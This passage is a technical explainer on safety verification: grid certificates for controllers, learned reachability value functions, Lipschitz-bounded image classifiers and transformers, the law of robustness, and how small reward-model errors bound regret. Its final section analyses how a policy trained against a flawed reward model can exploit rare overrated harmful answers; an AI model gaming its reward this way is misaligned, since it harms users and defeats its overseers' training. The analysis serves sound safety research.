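where V(cell) is the lower bound over the cell. To see why this works, move from the grid point to another state in the cell. For each value of the noise, V at the next state rises by at most τK, so its exponential grows by a factor of at most exp(τK). The subtracted τK cancels that factor, and the exponential of V falls on average throughout the cell. The left-hand side is at least as large as the plain expected value of V, which makes the condition on each step harder to meet, but in practice the much lower threshold matters more.

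Checking the logarithm works on a much coarser grid than checking the exponential directly. For example, if ρ = 0.9999, K = 20, τ = 0.001 and V is 5 in some cell, the certificate there is exp(5), or about 148.4. The logarithmic condition allows an expected next value of up to 145.5. A direct check has to use the certificate's steepest possible slope, which is 10,000 times K, and would require an expected next value below −51.6. This is impossible because the certificate is never negative. For the direct check to allow 145.5, the grid would have to be more than 60 times finer in each direction, which means over 3,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

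Another improvement concerns the bound on each network's Lipschitz constant. Consider a network with two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

and the output h₁ + 2h₂. Changing x₁ by 1 can change h₁ by 4 and h₂ by 1, a total of 5. Changing h₂ by 1 changes the output by 2. Multiplying the layers gives a bound of 10. But most of the change in the first layer goes to h₁, which counts only half as much in the output as h₂. If the measure of distance between the layers gives h₁ a weight of ½, the first layer contributes ½ × 4 + 1 = 3, and the bound drops to 6.

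The weighted method still uses only the fact that the ReLU doesn't increase distances. But ReLU(x) is also the average of x and |x|. For the x half, the two layers act as a single matrix, which gives a bound of 2. Averaging this with the bound of 6 for the |x| half gives 4, which is exact because the network equals 4x₁ − x₂ near the point (1, 0).

An algorithm finds the best weights layer by layer, working backwards from the output. Computing the full bound takes 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, a solver that keeps improving its bound as it runs, takes 0.5 seconds to produce a first bound that is 40 percent larger on average, and usually more than 100 seconds to find a tighter bound than this one. A typical benchmark takes three to ten rounds of verification at about 20 seconds each, so waiting for a tighter bound may take more time than it saves.

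Using separate Lipschitz constants for the state and the action can also tighten the bound. The constant L_f covers changes in both together, but some systems are much more sensitive to one than to the other. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the next state changes by up to 3 times a change in the state, but only 0.2 times a change in the action. With L_π = 3, separate constants give 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6 instead of 3 × 4 = 12. In the pendulum benchmark, the two constants are 1.79 and 8.4, which give 27 with the same L_π. A steep policy is therefore much easier to verify in the first system than in the second.

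### Run times

Badings and colleagues compared the full method with their own implementation of the earlier approach, which lacks both the logarithms and the tighter bounds. They ran each case ten times and counted it as failed if three or more runs took longer than 30 minutes. The table gives the average time to find a valid certificate for four systems with two state variables.

| System | Full method, 80% | Full method, 99.9999% | Highest probability for the earlier approach |
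|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47 s | 42 s | 99.9% in 699 s |
| Linear, harder layout | 103 s | 175 s | none |
| Pendulum | 77 s | 137 s | 80% in 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 69 s | 137 s | 80% in 252 s |

Logarithms account for most of the improvement. Using them alone was enough to prove 99.9999 percent on every system except the harder layout, while the tighter Lipschitz bounds alone did not reach that level on any system. Adding these bounds to the logarithms cut the time for the pendulum from 218 to 137 seconds and made the proof possible for the harder layout.

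The initial policies in these tests were trained with a penalty on high Lipschitz constants. The researchers also tried policies trained by four standard algorithms without this penalty. The method could still verify most of them at 99.9999 percent, but no single choice of settings worked for every system.

### Conditions on the proof

The certificate applies to the real machine only if the equations describe it accurately. The verifier needs the function f, its Lipschitz constants and the distribution of the noise. The noise must be bounded, and the state must never leave the region that the grid covers. If the real next state can differ from the model's by 0.005, a certificate with L_V = 2 needs an extra margin of 0.01, which nearly doubles the margin of 0.0116 in the worked example. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to such errors for future work.

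The proof also depends on specifying the unsafe states correctly. A proof that a robot avoids two walls does not cover a third wall that was left off the list. The proof also assumes that the policy receives the exact state, so a separate margin is needed to cover sensor error.

The number of state variables is the tightest practical limit. On the triple integrator, which has three variables, the full method proved 99.9999 percent in 454 seconds. On a planar robot, which also has three, it proved 99.99 percent in 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999 percent. In preliminary tests on a drone model simplified from twelve variables to four, it reached 99.99 percent within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs.

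### Safe sets from approximate value functions

DeepReach handles more state variables by learning a value function instead of computing it on a grid. Let g(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for collisions. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin over the next t seconds, starting from state x, under the best control and the worst disturbances. A state is safe over that period if V is positive.

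The value function satisfies the equation

max(∂V/∂t − H(x, ∇V), V − g) = 0

where H is the highest rate at which the controller can make V change as the machine moves, again under the worst disturbances. Either the smallest margin is the present one, so V = g, or V changes with t at the rate H. DeepReach trains a network to bring the left-hand side close to zero at random states and times, so it needs no examples of the correct answer. As *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains, the cost depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, and much less on the number of state variables. The paper also lists later improvements, including versions that start from approximate solutions by model predictive control and a method that avoids gradients by exploiting the bang-bang form of many optimal controls.

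For the safe set, accuracy in the sup norm is enough. Suppose the learned function V̂ differs from V by at most ε at every state. If V̂(x) > ε, then V(x) > 0 and the state x is safe. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε therefore excludes every unsafe state, whatever the slopes of V̂. It also excludes some safe states, but none where V > 2ε.

The controller is a different matter, because it comes from the gradient of the value function. At each state, it selects the action that raises V fastest. Consider a vehicle x metres from a wall, with a wind that pushes it towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second. The vehicle can add a speed u between −1 and 1, where positive values lead away from the wall. With u = 1 it moves away, so the smallest margin is always the present one and V(x, t) = x. Now suppose the learned function is

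V̂(x, t) = x + 0.01 t sin(10,000x)

For t up to 1 second, V̂ is within 0.01 of V, so all states where V̂ is above 0.01 are safe. But the slope of V̂ at t = 1 is 1 + 100 cos(10,000x), which is negative at nearly half of all positions. At those positions the controller steers the vehicle towards the wall at full speed. If the position readings have random errors of about 0.01 metres, which span many periods of the cosine, the controller chooses each direction about half the time. The chosen velocities then average close to zero, and the wind carries the vehicle into the wall.

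The training loss would not reveal the ripples. In this example H is never negative, so the first term inside the maximum is at most 0.01, and the second lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The left-hand side of the equation is therefore within 0.01 of zero everywhere, and even closer for smaller, faster ripples.

This is compatible with the main theoretical result on DeepReach. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that if the loss of a sequence of networks goes to zero, the networks converge to the true value function in the sup norm. The result holds for any training algorithm, even random search. It supports the method of moving the threshold, since ε goes to zero along with the loss. But because the result concerns a sequence of networks, it doesn't give a developer the value of ε for one finished network.

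The theorem also assumes that the gradient of the true value function V is locally Lipschitz, which many safety problems violate. For example, when a robot can pass a post on either side, V is the larger of the values for passing on the left and on the right. The gradient usually jumps where those two values are equal.

Without a known ε, the threshold of 0 is risky. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) warns that a learned value function can deviate substantially from the true one, and *ConDR* (2026) points out that the DeepReach loss treats errors in both directions equally, so unsafe states can be classified as safe. *ConDR* aims for a subsolution, a function for which the left-hand side of the equation is at most zero. If this inequality holds at every state and time, and the function is no higher than g at t = 0, the function never exceeds the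 true value, so every state it classifies as safe is safe. Proving that the inequality holds everywhere again requires checking between sampled points.

The 2022 paper gives a weaker guarantee. Its method looks for the largest set that lies inside the true safe set with a stated probability, and works for any learned value function and its corresponding policy.

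## Networks with a Lipschitz bound built in, from image classifiers to transformers

A grid proof has to check millions of states because each check covers only a small cell. But if an image classifier has a known Lipschitz constant, a single evaluation can prove that no small change to the image alters the decision. Researchers therefore build classifiers, and more recently language models, with a built-in limit on this constant that holds for all inputs.

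A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a carefully chosen change to the input, usually too faint to see, that causes the network to pick a different class.

### The certified radius

Let f(x) be the vector of scores, L its Lipschitz constant, and m the lead of the top score over the runner-up at x. The decision changes only if this lead falls to zero. The lead shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises at the same time. If the score vector moves a distance of 1, each can change by 0.71 in this way, which closes a gap of √2, or about 1.41. A change of size r in the input moves the score vector by at most Lr, so it reduces the lead by at most √2·Lr. The decision therefore cannot change as long as

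r < m / (√2 · L)

For m = 1 and L = 10, this certified radius is 0.07. It applies to every other class too, because their scores are all at least m below the top score.

Distances here are Euclidean, with colour values between 0 and 1. A common test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness levels, or every colour value in a 32 by 32 image by less than one level.

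The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a chosen value. A correctly classified image with a smaller certified radius may still be safe from attacks of that size, since the certificate gives only a lower limit on the change an attacker needs.

The main alternative, randomised smoothing, adds noise to many copies of the image and takes the network's most common answer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, point out that each of its certificates takes thousands of evaluations and has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1 percent. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs only one evaluation of the network.

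### Training a network to suit the simple bound

The certificate is only useful if the known upper bound on L is small. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an easy bound to compute, but it is usually far too high for an ordinary network. Developers can train a network for which this bound is good enough, instead of looking for a better bound.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two small image classifiers, each with about 45 percent accuracy. The one trained normally had a Lipschitz bound of 7,619, and the one trained with limits on its weights had a bound of 15. Under attack, the accuracy of the network with limits fell more slowly. This level of accuracy therefore did not require a high bound, but nothing in ordinary training kept the bound low.

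The product is most accurate when every layer's matrix is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Each matrix then contributes a factor of exactly 1, and no layer stretches a direction that another one shrinks.

### How LipNeXt keeps its bound

LipNeXt is an image classifier with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It represents an image as a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Every block of the network applies steps that cannot increase the distance between two images:

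- It adds a learned pattern that marks each position. Both images receive the same pattern, so the distance between them stays the same.
- It mixes the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix.
- It moves a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions. Values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other, so this only rearranges numbers.
- It mixes the channels again, then takes the absolute value of three quarters of them and leaves the rest unchanged.

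The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so small changes usually keep their size, whereas a ReLU would erase any change among negative values. After the last block, the network reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values, which cannot increase distances either.

Most image networks use convolutions, which compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly reverse the sign of its values. Averaging adjacent pixels, for example, makes two images identical if they differ only by a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. LipNeXt uses shifts, and removing them lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 85.0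 to 62.2 percent.

An ordinary training step would destroy the orthogonality of the matrices. Earlier methods therefore trained unrestricted matrices and converted them into orthogonal ones, which requires expensive operations such as inverses and matrix square roots. LipNeXt instead multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, so the result is orthogonal again. The rotation is the exponential of a matrix A, and because training steps are small, a few terms of its series are enough:

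exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

LipNeXt uses this short version when the norm of A is below 0.05, which limits the stretch in distances to at most about two parts in ten million per step. These errors would add up over many steps, so training replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

This makes very large versions practical. Each step needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per matrix, and training works with 16-bit numbers, which modern chips process quickly. BRONet, an earlier network with orthogonal convolutions, relies on Fourier transforms with complex numbers and cannot fully use this hardware. On eight H100 processors, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

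### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with BRONet and with AOL, an older design with nearly orthogonal layers. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent at three radii. For the last two rows, the training data also included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
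| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, more data | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, more data | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At about the same size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was only slightly higher than BRONet's at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved its ordinary accuracy but reduced its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. Data mattered more than size in these results, since the artificial images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points, while quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised LipNeXt's by 2.0.

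ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger images, and earlier Lipschitz networks did poorly on it. The table includes LiResNet, which is trained by estimating each block's Lipschitz constant and penalising the product of these estimates.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, more data | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
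| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points at the smaller radius, but by only 0.5 points if BRONet also trains on artificial images. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 8.2 points, but has about forty times as many parameters. These comparisons do not separate the benefit of LipNeXt's design from that of its size. In a separate test with 400 of the classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 percent as the network became four times wider, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

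Requiring a larger radius greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. The network for radius 36/255 classified 57 percent of images correctly, and the one for radius 1 classified 41 percent. Even a radius of 1 is too small for an attacker to change every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by one brightness level.

### Are Lipschitz networks inherently weak?

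Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that any network can meet a Lipschitz limit after a change of scale. They were replying to some researchers who had concluded from low accuracy that the limit prevents a network from learning complicated classes. If a classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 500, dividing all its scores by 500 gives a classifier with a constant of 1. The two make the same decision on every input and are equally easy to attack. The certified radius also stays the same, because the top score's lead over the runner-up shrinks by the same factor as the constant.

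A low constant therefore means little without a large enough lead. It also doesn't restrict the shape of the boundary between two classes. For example, a score equal to the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however jagged the boundary is. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with this limit to 99.96 percent accuracy on images with random labels, so it could memorise them.

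They trace part of the poor accuracy to the training loss. The usual loss for two classes is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x)))

where y is the correct label, 1 or −1, and τ is a temperature that most software sets to 1. Suppose the closest examples of two classes are 0.2 apart and the network's constant is 1. It cannot give both examples a score of more than 0.1 on the correct side. With τ = 1, their loss is then 0.64, hardly better than the 0.69 for a score of zero. Training gains more by raising the scores of easy examples far from the boundary, even if it gets some difficult ones wrong. With τ = 100, the loss for the same scores is 0.00005, so training has a strong incentive to get the close examples right.

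Another common loss, the hinge loss, penalises every score below a chosen margin. In the same example, a margin of 1 is impossible to reach, but a margin of 0.1 is just within reach. With suitable settings, a small network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 88.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but settings that favour accuracy produce smaller certified radii.

This argument answers the claim that the Lipschitz bound itself makes classifiers weak, but large certified radii can still require giving up accuracy. If two images with different labels are 0.2 apart, no classifier can get both right with a certified radius above 0.1. The argument also does not apply to functions whose output value matters, since dividing a controller's output by 500 changes what the machine does.

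### The law of robustness

Even if a smooth function fits the data, representing it may take a much larger network than fitting the data alone requires. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021) considered networks with one hidden layer of k units, and data made up of n random points on a sphere in d dimensions with random labels of 1 or −1. They conjectured that any such network that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k), so keeping the constant bounded as n grows would require k to grow at least in proportion to n.

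Fitting the labels takes only about n/d units. For 100,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, that is 100 units, and the conjectured constant is then about 32. To bring it down to the order of 1, the network needs about 100,000 units, or one for each point. A network of that size is easy to construct. For each training point xᵢ with label yᵢ, use the unit

10 · yᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ · x − 0.9)

Each unit equals yᵢ at its own training point and zero outside a small region around it. In high dimensions these regions do not overlap, so the sum of all the units fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The conjecture implies that a much smaller network cannot fit every label and be about as smooth.

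Bubeck and Sellke later proved a universal law for a much wider range of networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with p parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least

√(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a constant of order 1 takes about nd.

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anybody sees the data. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, defines as follows. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) is at least t away from its average is at most

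2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

for some constant c. With d = 3,000 and c = L = 1, fewer than one input in a million gives a value more than 0.1 from the average. A smooth function is thus almost constant on typical inputs, so it can follow random noise in the labels only by luck. The probability of following it at n points shrinks roughly like exp(−nd/L²).

Training can pick whichever of a network's many functions happens to fit the data, but p parameters of limited size give only about exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit by chance, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

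For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 150 million. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images of about 150,000 values each, nd is about 190 billion, roughly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt. These are unreliable estimates of the network size needed, because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

The theorem applies only to networks that fit the noise, so a small network can still be smooth if it does not memorise mislabelled images. It also requires a limit on the size of the parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this requirement for two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor.

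Without isoperimetry, Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of about √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs. They also prove a lower bound of about n^(1/d) that holds however large the network is, because many points in a small space must lie close together. For 50,000 points, the second bound is about 224 in two dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, including networks with several outputs and data in which each point depends on the one before.

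Rescaling can give any classifier a low Lipschitz constant, so a law for classifiers also has to account for the top score's lead over the others. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) does this by combining the slope of the scores with the average confidence of the decisions. It finds that a classifier needs on the order of nd parameters to combine low training error with high stability. A smaller one can fit the data only with steep scores or weak confidence, either of which makes the certified radius small. A larger network makes a smooth solution possible, but training still has to find it.

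### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a vector. For each token, an attention layer multiplies the token's vector with those of the other tokens to determine how much weight each of them gets, then returns a weighted average.

Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0, R and −R, and all the layer's weight matrices equal 1. The token at 0 gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If it moves slightly towards R, the weight on R increases exponentially and the weight on −R falls. The slope of the output at this point is

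(1 + 2R²) / 3

This is 67 for R = 10 and about 6,700 for R = 100. The weight matrices are the same in both cases, so even if they are limited, there is no global Lipschitz constant unless something also limits the size of the vectors.

Newhouse and colleagues therefore limited the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the transformer's input token vectors to 1 and scaled down the products inside attention. An attention layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as long as the vectors it receives have an RMS size of at most 1. They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network and is not Lipschitz in its usual form.

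The connections between blocks also need to change. A transformer normally adds each block's output to its input. Even if every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so 24 such connections allow a constant of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues instead add 1/24 of the block's output to 23/24 of its input, which keeps the constant at 1.

### Holding down the weights during training

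After every training step, Newhouse and colleagues reduce any weight matrix that has become too large. Spectral normalisation does this by shrinking the whole matrix. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, mainly affects the directions that the matrix stretches most. It transforms every singular value σ in two steps:

σ′ = σ − ασ³, then σ″ = σ′ + ασ′³

For α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. The computer can apply these formulas to the whole matrix without calculating its singular values.

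Guaranteeing the limit requires a bound on how much a single training step can add to a matrix's spectral norm. AdamW does not bound the spectral norm of its steps, but the newer optimiser Muon does. If a Muon step can raise the norm by at most 0.01, α only has to be large enough to take 0.01 off a matrix at the limit. With Muon, ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a fixed percentage at each step, also enforces a strict limit. With a learning rate η and decay λ, a step adds at most η to a norm w and removes ληw, so growth stops at w = 1/λ.

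The fast version of spectral normalisation is only approximate, and in the large experiments it let norms exceed their limit by about 10 percent.

### A bound of 10 and a bound of 10²⁶⁴

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60 percent of the next characters in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. Newhouse and colleagues then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of tokens the model predicts correctly, and the last column gives the largest number inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

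| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard transformer) | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

The last model matched the standard transformer but needed four times as much training data. Training failed when the same architecture had no limit on its weights, so the limits were useful in practice even where the bound was useless as a certificate. If the top score leads the second by 10, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶², far too small to cover any real change to the input.

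The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is so large mostly because the calculation is loose. It assumes that every layer enlarges its input as much as the limits allow. The feed-forward block in each transformer layer has two weight matrices with norms of 16, so it can enlarge a vector by a factor of up to about 227. Even after averaging with the block's input, the calculated maximum size grows about tenfold. Twelve such blocks alone raise it from 1 to over 10¹², although the largest value in the test batch was 160. The limit for each attention layer depends on the product of two such sizes, which squares the overestimate.

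The small internal values do not prove that the network has a small Lipschitz constant. A network can be steep while its values stay small. Newhouse and colleagues also measured these values on ordinary text, and an attacker might find inputs that produce larger ones. They describe the bound as possibly loose and report no lower limit on the true constant, so the model's actual steepness is unknown.

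It is also unclear whether a low bound makes the drop to 21 percent unavoidable. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove that a low constant does not by itself stop a transformer from representing smooth functions. Their attention layer moves a token's vector one step downhill on a convex function defined by the other tokens. If the step is short enough, it never increases the distance between two vectors. On the function Mx²/2, for instance, a step of size η takes x to (1 − ηM)x, and the factor stays between −1 and 1 if η is at most 2/M.

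The theorem applies to functions that change by at most 1 per unit of change in one token and by at most C per unit of change in its context, the set of all tokens in the text. For any such function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some transformer of this type meets the same two limits and stays within that error of the function everywhere in the region. The proof covers functions with one output, while a language model returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. It also does not show how large the transformer has to be or whether training would find it. Furuya and colleagues add that the safe step size depends on quantities in each layer that may be hard to certify in practice.

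Their measure of distance between contexts also limits how much a single token can affect the output. It is the average distance tokens must move to turn one context into the other. If one token out of 1,000 moves by 1, the contexts are at most 0.001 apart, so with C = 1 the output changes by at most 0.001. Under this limit, a single "not" in a long contract could hardly change the model's output.

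### Close in distance, different in meaning

A certified radius guarantees that a classifier's decision stays the same within that radius, but the decision may still be wrong. Suppose a classifier reads doses from images of prescriptions, and two images are identical except for a decimal point that turns 15 mg into 1.5 mg. If the point covers four pixels and differs from the background by 28 percent of full brightness, the two images are 0.97 apart. A certified radius of 1 around the first image then guarantees that the classifier will give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them.

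Many harmless changes are too large for the certificate to cover. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 5 percent of the full range moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8, about 20 times the usual certified radius of 36/255. The classifier may still handle the brighter image correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

The mismatch is worse for text. In the transformer with a bound of 10, the RMS norm averages over the whole vocabulary, so a single score can change a lot while the norm changes little. With about 50,000 tokens and a lead of 1, the certificate covers a change of only 0.0003 in the RMS size of a token's vector. Replacing a word usually changes the vector far more than that, so no realistic edit to the text falls within the certificate. For example, if the old and new vectors both have an RMS size of 1 and are at right angles, the change is 1.41.

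A much larger radius would not solve this. Words with opposite meanings, such as "increase" and "decrease", often appear in similar sentences and can have similar vectors, while two paraphrases of a request may share few tokens. A radius large enough to cover the paraphrases could also cover the opposites, and a safety filter would then have to treat them alike.

A large certified radius is not evidence that an input resembles the training data. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input, has training points at −1 and 1, and predicts the sign of f(x) = x. At x = 100, its certified radius is 100, even though the nearest training point is 99 away. To recognise unfamiliar inputs, a developer needs a separate test, such as the distance to the nearest training point.

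## What a small error in a reward model guarantees

Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for a reward model than for a classifier. If the model overrates some unusual behaviour, a policy trained against it can find that behaviour and repeat it. Developers usually know the model's average error on data similar to its training data, and want to infer from this that the policy will behave well.

A reward function R(s, a) scores action a in state s. The return of a policy is the sum of its rewards over a run, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In this section, R is the true reward function and R̂ is the learned one. The regret of a policy is the best possible return under R minus the policy's return under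 R.

### Low average error, high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask which training data make it safe to optimise a reward model. They measure the model's error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst policy. They then choose a maximum average error ε and an unacceptable level of regret L. A distribution D of state-action pairs is safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε on D, every policy that is optimal under that model has a regret below L. A single reward model that violates this condition makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

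Their positive result is that any distribution that gives every state-action pair some probability is safe, provided ε is small enough. An average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/p at any pair, where p is the smallest probability of any pair. Reducing ε therefore eventually forces R̂ close to R everywhere. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × p × L

and no condition of this form can be looser by more than a factor of √2. The range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so the limit on ε is never more than pL/√2. In a task with a million pairs, p is at most one in a million. For L = 0.1, the average error then has to be below 0.00000007. A language model chooses among far more than a million possible answers.

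Without such extreme accuracy, a reward model can have a low average error and still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose a chatbot receives a dangerous request, and the true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as Fluri and colleagues' example of a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose answers in this style make up 0.1 percent of the training data, and R̂ matches the true reward except that it scores them 1.1. Its average error is only 0.0011, but the best policy for R̂ always gives a harmful answer in this style, so its regret is as high as possible.

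The general theorem works the same way. Suppose a policy has a regret of at least L, and D gives a total probability below ε to all the pairs that the policy visits. Raising the reward of those pairs to the maximum changes the average by less than ε and makes the policy optimal for R̂, so D is unsafe.

Adding the missing style to the training data fixes one such case but may leave others. Every data distribution is unsafe if at least 1/ε policies have a regret of at least L and no two of them ever visit the same pair. The probabilities of all their pairs sum to at most 1, so for at least one of these policies, the pairs it visits have a total probability of at most ε. For ε = 0.01, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough.

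For a single request with one good answer (reward 1) and several bad ones (reward 0), D is safe if and only if every answer has a probability above ε. Otherwise, R̂ can give a rare bad answer a reward of 1, or a rare good answer a reward of 0, and stay within the permitted error. Fluri and colleagues prove that, in general, a set of linear inequalities determines which distributions are safe. Writing those inequalities down requires knowing the true reward, so developers cannot use them to check real training data.

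### What a penalty for leaving the reference policy changes

Developers rarely maximise R̂ alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its policy and a reference policy, usually the model before this stage. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference.

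If the data cover every pair and the reference policy is not already the best one for the penalised true reward, then training with this kind of regularisation is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy when ε is small enough. But the guarantee does not specify how large the improvement is, and the ε it requires is again tiny.

The penalty does not prevent the failure with rare answers. The best policy under a KL penalty gives answer a with a probability proportional to

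π_ref(a) × exp(R̂(a)/λ)

where π_ref is the reference policy. Suppose π_ref gives a certain harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, R̂ gives all other answers a score of 1, and λ = 0.1. For the trained policy to give the harmful answer 99 percent of the time, R̂ has to score it at 1 + 0.1 × ln(99 × 10⁶), or about 2.84. That is a large error, but it adds less than 0.000003 to the average error.

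The error is harder to detect when the answer is rarer, because the score it needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while its weight in the average shrinks in proportion to its probability. Human comparisons are also unlikely to reveal the error, since the answer appears in only about two of every million pairs drawn from the reference policy.

Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF. The training data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some low-reward answer a small enough probability. They expect language models to meet this condition, because these models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

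These theorems show that a reward model with low average error can still lead to disaster, but they don't show that training will produce one. Neural networks usually do better than their worst case, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how many observed failures arise this way. They call their results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

Some of these reward models depend on an isolated jump in the score, so a smoothness condition could rule them out. If R and R̂ both have small Lipschitz constants and every pair lies close to a training point, the covering bound limits the error at rare pairs too. For text, the bound is of little use when distance is measured between word vectors, because those distances are a poor guide to meaning.

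### From the largest error to a bound on regret

The picture changes if R̂ is within ε of R at every state-action pair, which is a condition on the sup norm. For any policy π, let J(π) be its true return and Ĵ(π) its return according to R̂. The two rewards differ by at most ε at each step, so the two returns differ by at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π* be the best policy for R and π̂ the best policy for R̂. We can split the regret of π̂ into three parts:

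J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The outer brackets are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one is at most zero, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 2, and the maximum possible return is 100.

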